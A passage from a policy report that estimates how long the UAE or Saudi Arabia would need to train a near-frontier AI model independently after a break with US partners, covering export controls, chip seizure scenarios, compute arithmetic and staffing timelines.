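xAI's models stayed competitive after it lost its founders. In August Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on an index of agentic tasks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026), which relied on a post Musk had shared. In November Musk conceded that the next version would trail Anthropic's newest model, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). A laboratory can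 evidently survive the loss of its founders if it can hire replacements in California. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI, so even a company with its own frontier laboratory has found some of its chips worth more to others.

High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, founded DeepSeek in July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took about ten times as much. DeepSeek has since stayed close to the frontier without reaching it. Its researchers put V4 about three to six months behind the best models in April 2026, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* describes the gap as feeling larger. At least five key researchers have left DeepSeek since mid-2025 for rivals such as Tencent and ByteDance, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*.

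Three founders from Google DeepMind and Meta started Mistral in Paris. Within ten months it had a respectable large model, but the model scored below GPT-4, which was then 11 months old. Mistral has had far less money and compute than the US leaders. In December 2025 it trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 H200s, about as many chips as MBZUAI uses, and the model was well behind the best US models.

Meta, which had an established laboratory, trained Llama 4 on about 100,000 H100s, half the number that *Grok 3 Scales Up* gives for xAI's Grok 3.

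Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025. A special version ranked second in a public contest judged by users, but the version that people could download ranked 32nd. Managers reportedly discussed abandoning the largest model, Behemoth. Meta then spent heavily to hire researchers from rivals. According to Epoch AI, it had still not released its next generation of models a year after Llama 4. Lambert suspected that Meta had not yet worked out how to organize its talent. In his account, large teams fail when managers defend their territory or impose technical choices that experiments do not support.

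South Korea is the closest parallel to a Gulf government's effort. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build national models, with a target of 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage and dropped the other two, including Naver, which had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry judged that this breached its independence rule. The three remaining teams had trained models with roughly 100 billion to 519 billion parameters in about five months. But LG, SK Telecom and Naver had been building language models for years, so the program paid for existing teams to grow.

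The labs that succeeded took about one to two years to go from serious funding to a near-frontier model. MBZUAI's institute was still six to fifteen months behind the US frontier 16 months after its launch, which puts it closer to Mistral than to xAI.

### Why one to two years may be too short

xAI and Mistral hired people who had already built leading models elsewhere, so their clocks started with years of experience in hand. DeepSeek's founding date flatters it as well, because High-Flyer had bought thousands of AI chips and hired engineers before 2023.

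People also remember the newcomers that succeeded more readily than those that dropped out. Inflection, a California start-up, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and had a model close to GPT-4 by March 2024. Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff that month, and Inflection stopped competing to build frontier models. A Gulf laboratory could lose its team in the same way.

The frontier was also easier to reach in 2023. GPT-4 remained the best model for about a year, and Grok-2, trained with 15,000 H100s, came close to GPT-4's successors. Today's leading labs train with far more chips, and OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The newcomers could also hire foreign staff and use foreign suppliers, although DeepSeek faced limits on chips.

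One to two years is therefore a fair range for a team with experienced leaders, plenty of chips and free access to the world market. For a country that has to assemble its core team first, two to four years is a better guess, and it may never succeed.

### AI agents in place of staff

AI agents now do much of the coding and a growing part of the research at leading laboratories, so a newcomer may need fewer people than xAI or DeepSeek did. Heim told ChinaTalk that a company with ten times the compute of a competitor has, in effect, ten times as many AI "employees". This could especially help the Gulf states, which have many chips but few engineers, because they could use the chips to run agents that make up for the shortage.

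New laboratories seem to be staying small. Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean and three other senior Google researchers founded, advertises for a "small, in-person team", according to FutureSearch. But its founders are among the most experienced people in the field, so if agents are replacing anyone there, they are replacing junior staff.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI agents can't yet replace the researchers at a frontier laboratory. In April, Epoch AI judged that agents had perhaps sped up work at frontier companies noticeably, but not yet enough to transform it. Agents have improved a great deal since then. On November 17, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee on tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch AI is a research group, so those tasks may differ from the work of training a model.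 OpenAI's target for an autonomous AI researcher is March 2028, according to SemiAnalysis.

Agents also cannot speed up all of the work. Suppose a project takes 24 months and agents do half of it five times as fast. It would still take a little over 14 months, because the other half consists of waiting for training runs, repairing machines and persuading people to move. Even if the agents' half took no time, the project would take 12 months.

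The best agents are American products that run on servers controlled by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies can see what customers do and cut them off. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, as Denain and Wu note. A Gulf state would most need agents after a break with Washington, when it would also be most likely to lose access to the American ones.

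A Gulf laboratory that lost access to American agents could still use others. Anyone can download the weights of strong Chinese models such as Kimi K3, and a state could run them on its own chips for as long as the chips lasted. The laboratory would also keep the software that American agents had already written. The loss would set it back by months of AI progress, a serious delay but one it could recover from.

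Leading laboratories use agents too, with unreleased models and more chips. Epoch AI expects this to widen the gap between rich and poor laboratories over the next few years. Agents will therefore help a Gulf state more in reaching today's frontier than in catching up with one that is moving faster.

The UAE can gain more from AI agents than Saudi Arabia can, because it already has researchers who know what to ask for and can tell when a result is wrong. Humain's most promising use of them is to repeat documented work. A handful of engineers with good agents could plausibly rebuild K2 Horizon from its published code, data and logs. Saudi Arabia would then have trained a large general model from scratch, though one well over a year behind the frontier.

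## What stops working if the partnerships end

An Nvidia chip does not stop running on the day a partnership ends. Nvidia stated in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, and the driver, the program that lets a server use the chip, does not have to contact Nvidia to work. What a Gulf government would lose depends on who leaves and what they take with them. A rupture is the end of a partnership with US firms or the US government, whole or partial, that leaves chips in the host country. It can take four forms:

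- In a sales stop, Washington ends new deliveries, but everything already installed keeps running with its usual support.
- In a departure, American operators and tenants leave with their staff, software and models.
- In a seizure, the host state takes over servers that US companies own.
- Under sanctions, Washington also penalizes the state's own AI companies.

| | Fails at once | Fails within months | Fails within years |
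|---|---|---|---|
| Sales stop | Planned deliveries | Growth, once engineers have installed the last chips | The stock's rank against newer chips |
| Departure | Clusters that US staff run, and the US models on them | Repairs that need the manufacturer's help | Security updates and spare parts |
| Seizure | The same, plus any data the owners can erase | Service from companies outside the US that fear US penalties | A growing share of the racks, as engineers strip some to repair others |
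| Sanctions | US cloud accounts, AI agents, dollar payments and American staff | Supplies from other US allies | Every legal source of advanced chips except China |

### If only new sales stop

A halt in sales would affect Humain sooner than G42. The Rubin chips it expects in mid-2027 make up more than nine-tenths of the computing power in its October 2026 plan. If sales stopped before then, the plan would shrink to about 6,000 B300s. The UAE would keep whatever chips had arrived for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE but would not get those for the other 800 MW. Goods already in transit might still arrive. The November 2026 rule on remote access gave qualifying shipments 30 days to arrive, according to Morrison Foerster.

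Neither state could buy advanced chips from Taiwan or South Korea instead. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope in November.

Chinese laboratories have worked under a partial ban on chip sales for years. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and released it 15 months after Washington barred their sale to China. A skilled team can therefore do strong work for a year or two with chips bought before a cutoff.

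Over three years, missing out on new chips would set G42 back far more than losing old ones. If 5 percent of its 35,000 licensed chips broke every year and nobody could replace them, G42 would still have about 30,000 after three years. At 10 percent a year, it would have about 25,500. Over the same period, the largest training runs would grow 64-fold at their recent pace.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that Nvidia's deals with G42 and Humain depend on agreements between governments, which he gave as a reason to expect the deals to survive a change of chief executive at Nvidia. This also makes the deals most vulnerable to a dispute between those governments.

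### If American operators and tenants leave

In Saudi Arabia's data center business, the kingdom supplies the building, the power and the lease, and the tenant brings the chips, models and customers. Marks calls this the landlord model in *The Landlord Question*. If the tenants left, the kingdom would still have the building and its strong grid connection, but the building would be empty if the tenants could ship their servers out, and the kingdom would be locked out of any servers that stayed.

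If OpenAI and Oracle left Stargate UAE but the chips remained, the training and chatbot work would stop the same day, because the departing staff would close their accounts and delete or take the model weights. The electricity and cooling would probably continue, since Khazna, the company building the data halls, is Emirati.

G42's engineers would then have to:

1. regain control of the small management computer inside each server, which can restart the machine and reinstall its software;
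2. install an operating system and Nvidia's drivers, which are free to download;
3. set up a scheduler, for which good free programs exist;
4. map and test the network that connects the racks;
5. run test jobs for long enough to find the faulty parts.

A competent team could probably get a few thousand chips working within weeks. A cluster of 100,000 would more likely take several months, because even rare faults occur constantly at that scale and the people who knew how this cluster behaved would be gone.

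Few of the software licenses would matter for training. Nvidia's CUDA, the programming layer that most AI code relies on, is free and keeps working without a contract. Nvidia charges for its enterprise package and for software that splits one chip among several virtual machines, but training runs use whole chips and don't need the splitting software. The team would mostly lose the manufacturer's technical support, such as corrected firmware for a network switch or advice on a fault that only Nvidia has seen.

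The next problem would be cooling and spare parts. A GB300 rack holds 72 chips that share liquid cooling and internal network switches, so a failed pump or switch can idle all 72. G42's 35,000 chips would fill about 490 racks. Its engineers could strip one rack in ten for parts and still have 90 percent of the computing power, until a part that wears out at the same age in every rack began to fail.

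A departure would also raise two legal questions that Marks says are unsettled: whose law governs the weights of a model that a US laboratory trains in a Saudi data center, and whether Riyadh could refuse an American demand to hand over such a model. The laboratories will probably settle these questions in practice by keeping the weights encrypted and the keys abroad.

### If the host state takes the servers

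A seizure would yield the most chips. If the UAE government can now direct 10 to 20 percent of the advanced AI chips on its territory, taking the rest would give it five to ten times as many. Saudi Arabia would gain much less until the large sites for American customers are built.

The closest parallel is Russia's seizure of foreign aircraft. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western leasing companies demanded the return of more than 400 airliners. That March, Russia passed a law letting its airlines re-register the planes and keep flying them. BIS responded by listing aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent breach of US export rules, and warned that anyone in any country who refueled, repaired or supplied parts for them could face penalties.

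Russian airlines kept flying, but Reuters reported in August 2022 that they, including Aeroflot, were stripping some jets to repair others. They carried about 95 million passengers that year, down from 111 million in 2021. Part of that fall came from closed airspace and airports rather than missing parts.

This suggests that seized servers could also run for years. However, an AI chip is outdated in about four years and its parts come from a few companies, while an airliner flies for 25 years and has a large worldwide market in used parts. Faults are easier to handle in servers, though, because an engineer can switch off a faulty one and carry on with the rest, whereas airlines have to keep each plane safe.

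Seizing a data center would not give the captors the models if the American owners had prepared for it. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) recommends that the owners keep frontier weights in secure enclaves, protected parts of a chip that decrypt data only after checking that the machine and its software are approved. Whoever seized the site would then have only encrypted files. The article also recommends contracts with automatic "snapbacks", which would cut a partner's share of compute as soon as banned equipment or personnel appeared at a site.

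The larger risk would be to the Gulf states' investments abroad, which Western governments could freeze, as they froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. The Gulf's sovereign wealth funds have much more than that invested abroad, much of it in the United States. The servers in the first stage of Stargate UAE are worth only a few billion dollars, so no government would risk those investments for the chips alone.

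### If Washington sanctions the AI companies

The US Entity List, which BIS runs, bars unlicensed shipments of American goods and technology to a named company but does not forbid Americans to work there. The Treasury's list of blocked persons freezes a company's assets under US jurisdiction and bars Americans, wherever they live, from nearly all dealings with it.

If BIS put G42 on the Entity List, G42 would lose chips, parts and technical updates. If the Treasury blocked G42, American citizens on its staff would also have to resign, its dollar payments would stop, and Core42 would lose the use of its machines in Minneapolis. Neither measure would apply to MBZUAI unless it was listed too or counted as part of a blocked owner. If the Treasury blocked the university, the California team that leads much of its K2 work could no longer work for it.

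In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended Entity List controls to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspended the change. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. If the suspension then lapses, adding G42 to the list would automatically extend the controls to its subsidiary Core42.

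China's chip industry shows what can happen when US law restricts the work of American staff abroad. In October 2022 the US government barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a license. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and US equipment firms pulled engineers out of Chinese plants. Production continued, and within a year the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making a fairly advanced processor for a Huawei phone.

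Huawei itself recovered more slowly. The US put it on the Entity List in May 2019, but a temporary license let US companies keep supporting its existing phones and networks for over a year. The US did more damage in September 2020, when it stopped foreign factories from using American technology to make Huawei's chips. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, and its new phone processor did not appear until August 2023. During those three years Huawei had tens of thousands of engineers and a large home market, which G42 and Humain lack.

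The closest precedent for a sanctioned Gulf laboratory is Sber, Russia's largest bank. Sber built a supercomputer with Nvidia A100s in 2021, and the United States imposed blocking sanctions on the bank in April 2022. Sber continued its AI work and launched GigaChat, a chatbot based on its own language model, a year later. But the model was well behind GPT-4, and Sber had no lawful way to buy the chips it needed to catch up.

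Companies also cut customers off when the law does not strictly require it. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services within days, although neither US nor Indian law had changed. It restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court. Humain and G42 depend on American companies for much more than email, so a similar suspension could disrupt them more.

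### What Washington can still do after delivery

Several US export controls still apply after a chip is delivered. Re-exporting the chip or transferring it within the host country still requires a license. More broadly, nobody may knowingly service, finance, store or use an item involved in a breach of the rules, as the aircraft case illustrates. If the UAE seized Microsoft's servers, an engineer from a European cooling company who repaired them could be breaking US law.

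The November 2026 rule added a control on how owners use chips after delivery. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when a data center switches from a permitted use to selling large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, even if its current owner had no part in the original sale. Under the same rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower rank in the export control system, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The UAE has more to lose than Saudi Arabia because it won a higher rank only in July.

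American law has weaker control over computing rented remotely. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The interim final rule narrows this exemption for Chinese customers. An Emirati company that rents servers in Texas still needs no export license, so to stop it Washington would have to use sanctions or pressure the American provider.

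Most of the current effort goes into tracking where chips are. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in AI chips (neoclouds) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Core42 and Humain fit that description. The software lets a customer prove to BIS auditors which chips it has and where they are, and more than 100,000 chips already use it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes it as a free, open-source service that also monitors the chips' health and uses cryptography to check their integrity. A government that had broken with Washington could remove the software, but the loss of its reports would be a warning.

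Congress may make such checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act. Under the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Commerce would choose among inspections and other methods. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the text and objects that it allows "periodic" inspections, whereas nuclear inspectors insist on short notice so that nobody can move the evidence. In June Huizenga (2026), a Michigan congressman, filed an amendment that begins with a study of how to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted or accessed a chip.

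The toughest option is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time the reply. At the speed of light in fiber, a reply after three milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometers of the server, however the owner routes the traffic. The test can show that a chip is not in China, but it could hardly detect a move from Abu Dhabi to Fujairah, and it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

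The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the chip-tracking mandates potentially infeasible in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

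The bill is one of three that congressional leaders plan to attach to the annual defense authorization act:

| Bill | Main effect | Bearing on the Gulf |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location or inventory checks on exported AI chips | Covers new imports and chips that change hands |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and gives Congress 30 days to block some other licenses | Could slow Humain's licenses if the final text reaches beyond countries of concern |
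| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines in China | Limits how many chips China could sell to anyone |

*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), published by Senator Banks's office in July, described the three bills as headed for the Senate's version of the act. The last holdout, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, agreed on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text, and none of the bills was law. Even if the president signs them this month, the House committee's deadline would give Commerce until late 2027 to impose location checks. Chips that reached Abu Dhabi or Riyadh before then would need the checks only if somebody transferred the chips.

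Like the November rule, these bills would barely affect a government that keeps its chips at home and trains its own model.

### Access to models can end too

The US government has also shown that it can force a company to withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

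The order was not aimed at the Gulf and lasted only 19 days, but it shows how little warning a customer may get. A Gulf laboratory that relied on Claude to write its training code would have needed a replacement that week. A three-week interruption would be a minor disruption to a two-year project, but if the partnerships ended, the cutoff might be indefinite.

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's special export category for model weights, so the government evidently did not need that category in June. Such an order cannot recall weights that a state has already downloaded.

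### Chinese chips and Chinese clouds

China is the only country that could sell the Gulf advanced chips without American permission, but its best chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, quotes former US official Chris McGuire's estimate that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. FDD Action and McGuire both have an interest in stressing the gap, but Epoch AI's data on Huawei's Horinger site also indicate that Huawei is behind. At that site's ratio of computing power to electricity, matching the 253,000 H100-equivalents planned for the first stage of Stargate UAE would take about 530 MW of Huawei equipment, compared with 200 MW of Nvidia's.

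The Gulf states can afford the electricity. At the Saudi electricity rate for cloud computing that Marks cites, $0.048 per kilowatt-hour, the extra 330 MW would cost about $140 million a year. That is under 2 percent of what Epoch AI estimates the first stage of Stargate UAE cost to build.

Supply is the harder limit. By McGuire's ratio, replacing the 35,000 GB300s licensed to one Gulf company would take 175,000 of Huawei's best chips. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has presumably grown since, but Chinese laboratories are short of compute themselves. Beijing would have to put supplying a Gulf ally ahead of its own developers' next models, and the MATCH Act could make that choice more difficult.

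Training on Huawei's Ascend chips is possible but difficult. Huawei's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of them. The same year, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei engineers on site, and gone back to Nvidia. MBZUAI's team is used to Nvidia clusters and has software written for them, so it would have to rewrite code and relearn which faults to expect. It also could not easily use both kinds of chip in one training run.

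Chinese cloud companies could help sooner than Chinese chips. Huawei already has a cloud region in Riyadh, and War on the Rocks notes that some Saudi buyers found it the quicker choice when American providers faced extra reviews. But a state that rented from Huawei would replace one foreign operator with another and still not decide what the machines ran.

Chinese firms could also rent data centers that Americans had left. Marks considers them the most natural customers for Gulf capacity, because they need compute and the leading US laboratories have committed most of their training to other providers through 2027. The November rule would be an obstacle if the chips were American. Humain could accept Chinese customers without breaking its promise to avoid Chinese technology.

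The risk of turning to China depends on what a state still has to lose. If US chip sales stopped, buying from Huawei could bring on sanctions that the state had so far avoided. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been made in breach of US rules, so using them anywhere could expose a company to penalties. That threat would deter a company much less once Washington had blocked it completely.

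If the UAE returned to Huawei, it would endanger G42's license-free imports, the cluster for OpenAI and any plan for G42 to become an American company. Saudi Arabia would lose less today, because it has fewer American chips and needs a license for each purchase anyway. Its main losses would be the 500 MW site with xAI and the Rubin chips due in 2027. Both states also rely on American air defenses, which may matter more to them than the chips after a year of Iranian attacks.

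## How long independent training would take

The work that makes up a state's breakout time falls into four stages:

- Chips: engineers take over a cluster, or clear one that the state already controls, and get it running as a single machine.
- Team and methods: the laboratory hires researchers, prepares data and runs the experiments that settle the model's design.
- Pre-training: the cluster carries out the long main calculation.
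- Post-training and testing: the team teaches the model to reason and use tools, then checks the result.

Some of this work can go on at the same time, so the estimate is a sum with a correction:

breakout time = chips + team + pre-training + post-training − overlap

The main steps that can overlap are setting up the chips and recruiting the team, so only the slower of the two delays the project. Pre-training has to wait for both, and post-training has to wait for pre-training, although staff can write practice tasks in advance. The estimates here therefore count the time for the slower of the first two steps, then add the time for pre-training and any remaining post-training.

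Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss at the end of pre-training can forecast how strong the pre-trained model is. That loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. A Gulf laboratory could therefore find out early that its model was weak, but it would learn only from post-training whether the model matched the best.

### What a cluster can compute

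Pre-training is the one stage whose length simple arithmetic can estimate:

FLOP = chips × speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

The EU's guidelines for general-purpose AI models include a method of this kind, which *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models for "sovereign AI", applies stage by stage. For the 35,000 GB300s that Washington licensed to each Gulf company in 2025, running at 35 percent of peak speed for 90 days, the formula gives:

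35,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The estimate here uses a speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second for each GB300 chip, working with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The cloud provider Verda gives this figure for the chip without sparsity, a way of skipping multiplications by zero that rarely helps in large training runs. NVIDIA lists 360 × 10^15 for a rack of 72 chips, or 5 × 10^15 per chip, which is twice as high because it includes sparsity.

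No cluster reaches its peak performance, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and a fault can stop them all. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes 40 percent of peak to estimate the cluster size a large training run needs. *Thomson* reports 85 percent for continued pre-training and 35 percent for its first stage of reinforcement learning, but its developers measured these rates on a small model, and a large cluster loses more time to faults. So 35 percent is cautious for pre-training and realistic for reinforcement learning. At 85 percent, the 35,000 chips would perform 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

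The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, with 90,000 to 100,000 GB300s, would perform 6.1 to 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

The full gigawatt is harder to convert to FLOP. Epoch AI projects about 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, which implies that the later buildings will use newer chips, presumably Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by speed on 8-bit numbers, and puts the whole site at 4 × 10^21 8-bit operations a second. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that Rubin is 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, whereas older chips are only twice as fast. At 35 percent of peak, the full site would perform about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days if its engineers could train in 8-bit, but only about 2.8 × 10^27 in 16-bit. The table and the estimates below use 16-bit speeds for every cluster.

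| Cluster | FLOP in 90 days | Days for 10^26 | Days for 3 × 10^26 | Days for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 GB300s | 2.4 × 10^26 | 38 | 113 | 378 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 6.8 × 10^26 | 13 | 40 | 132 |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW (2028) | 2.8 × 10^27 | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| OpenAI's Abilene site today | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3 | 10 | 33 |

The last row uses the 1,019,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

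### What a frontier model needs

The compute a frontier model needs is much less certain than the compute a cluster can supply. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025. When a developer discloses too little to calculate the figure, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's test scores. In a check on models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

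| Model | Estimated FLOP | Date of estimate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2025 | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2025 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2025 | Speculative, between 0.5 and 2 × 10^26 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2025 | High precision |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | At most 10^26 | December 2026 | Developer's statement |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10^26 | December 2026 | A forum commenter's guess |

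Estimates of training compute differ widely even for a single model. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, puts GPT-4.5 at about 3 × 10^26 operations, nearly five times Epoch AI's figure, because it assumes that OpenAI used about 100,000 H100s. Together, those chips could perform 10^20 operations a second. The 35,000 GB300s licensed to G42 are almost as fast in total, so on paper G42 could repeat the largest training runs of 2024.

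According to backslashN, Anthropic disclosed on December 4 that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. Nesov replied that the statement covers most of this year's models, so the strongest could have used more, and guessed 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0. Nesov had earlier guessed the same figure for the Claude Opus 4 series, parts of which now appear to have used less than a third of it.

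Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If that growth rate had continued, the largest run would now use about 5 × 10^27, fifty times the limit Anthropic gave for most of its models.

Better methods probably explain much of the difference. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The compute used in the largest training run is therefore a poor guide to how much a frontier model needs.

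A reasonable estimate for training a model as strong as today's best is 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, with 3 × 10^26 in the middle. The low end assumes methods as good as Anthropic's, which MBZUAI and Humain do not have.

### How fast the requirement falls

The cost of matching a given model falls every year. An older report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives a slower rate, in which a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 would cost single-digit millions to replicate in 2026. That is a fall of roughly tenfold in three years, or a little over twofold a year.

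Both figures include gains from better methods and from cheaper chips. A state under a sales ban benefits only from better methods that other laboratories publish or that it can work out itself. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar improves by about 1.5 times a year. Dividing that out leaves a gain from methods of roughly 1.5 to 2.7 times a year. Nesov guesses that the gain for 2026 will be about threefold.

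The price of using AI has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year for a fixed level of performance, according to Epoch AI. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that AI prices are dropping faster than those of any other transformative technology in history. But these are prices for running finished models, so they are weak evidence about the cost of training one.

At the rate derived from the CNAS figure, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need about 3.7 × 10^26 a year from now. Every team would need at least several months to prepare, so the cases below use 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training. If the requirement stayed at 10^27, a 35,000-chip run would take just over a year, almost nine months longer than at 3 × 10^26.

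### Four cases with a fixed target

Suppose first that the state wants to match today's best public model, however long that takes. Claude Fable 5.2 is a suitable target. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it set a record of 174 in November on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score.

The pre-training figures below come from the formula. The lengths of the other stages are judgments based on the one to two years that experienced newcomers such as xAI took, the six-to-fifteen-month gap between MBZUAI's K2 Horizon and the US frontier at its release, and the four months Ai2 spent post-training Tülu 3. All the UAE cases assume that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE has opened.

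| Case | Working chips | Chips (months) | Team (months) | Pre-training (months) | Post-training (months) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, sales stop | 35,000 | 1–3 | 6–14 | 1–4 | 4–8 | 11–26 months |
| UAE, departure | 100,000 | 3–6 | 12–24 | 1–2 | 6–10 | 19–36 months |
| UAE, seizure and sanctions | 100,000 | 6–12 | 24–42 | 1–2 | 8–14 | 33–58 months |
| Saudi Arabia, sales stop | 18,000 | 1–4 | 16–30 | 2–7 | 6–12 | 24–49 months |

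#### The UAE after a sales stop

In this scenario, Washington ends new chip deliveries and everything else continues. G42 gives the project all the chips it could buy under its 2025 license, about a third of the roughly 100,000 the UAE would have. That is more than the 10 to 20 percent the government could probably direct today.

MBZUAI's team stays together, including its leaders in California, and keeps its access to American AI agents. It has already trained six models in one family, so it mainly needs to grow, improve its data and learn to do reinforcement learning on a much larger scale.

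If G42 could spare only 15,000 chips, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take nearly nine months instead of four, and the upper estimate would rise from 26 to 31 months.

#### The UAE after a departure

In the next case, OpenAI and Oracle leave Stargate UAE but the servers stay. Epoch AI thinks G42 is the likely owner, so the state could take over the whole cluster without seizing anything. The state would then control most of the advanced chips in the country, apart from those in data centers run by Microsoft and other cloud companies.

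Pre-training would take a month or two at most, but the whole project would take longer than it would after a sales stop. The cluster's operators would be gone, so researchers would have to wait while G42's engineers learned to run 100,000 chips. Researchers with careers in the United States would also have more reason to refuse an Emirati job.

#### The UAE after a seizure and sanctions

Suppose the government takes every advanced chip in the country, perhaps 150,000, but a third never work properly because of missing parts, lost passwords or faults that only the manufacturer understands. It would then have 100,000 working chips, the same number as after a departure.

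Treasury sanctions would meanwhile force out the project's American staff, possibly including MBZUAI's California team. The state would have to rebuild its research leadership with people willing to work for a sanctioned employer. The estimate is three to five years if the state succeeds, but it may well fail.

#### Saudi Arabia after a sales stop

Humain is assumed to have 18,000 GB300s, the size of the first cluster in its 2025 plan, and to control nearly all of them. Its engineers already run Nvidia machines, so the chips would be ready quickly. Preparing the team would take much longer, because Humain has published no evidence of a large training run from scratch.

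Epoch AI lists one Saudi model, Aramco Metabrain AI from the state oil company, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the compute of MBZUAI's K2-V2. Epoch AI based this low-precision estimate on the model's size and training data, so it is not evidence of the model's quality. If Aramco's own engineers ran the training, Humain could borrow people who have managed a larger run than MBZUAI has. Because of this possibility, the lower figure for the Saudi team is 16 months rather than two years.

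### Why the team takes longest

Hiring and experiments account for a little over half of the total time after a sales stop in the UAE, about two-thirds in the Saudi case and after a departure, and more than 70 percent after a seizure. Doubling G42's chips would cut the upper estimate of 26 months by about two months, while halving the time the team needs would cut it by seven.

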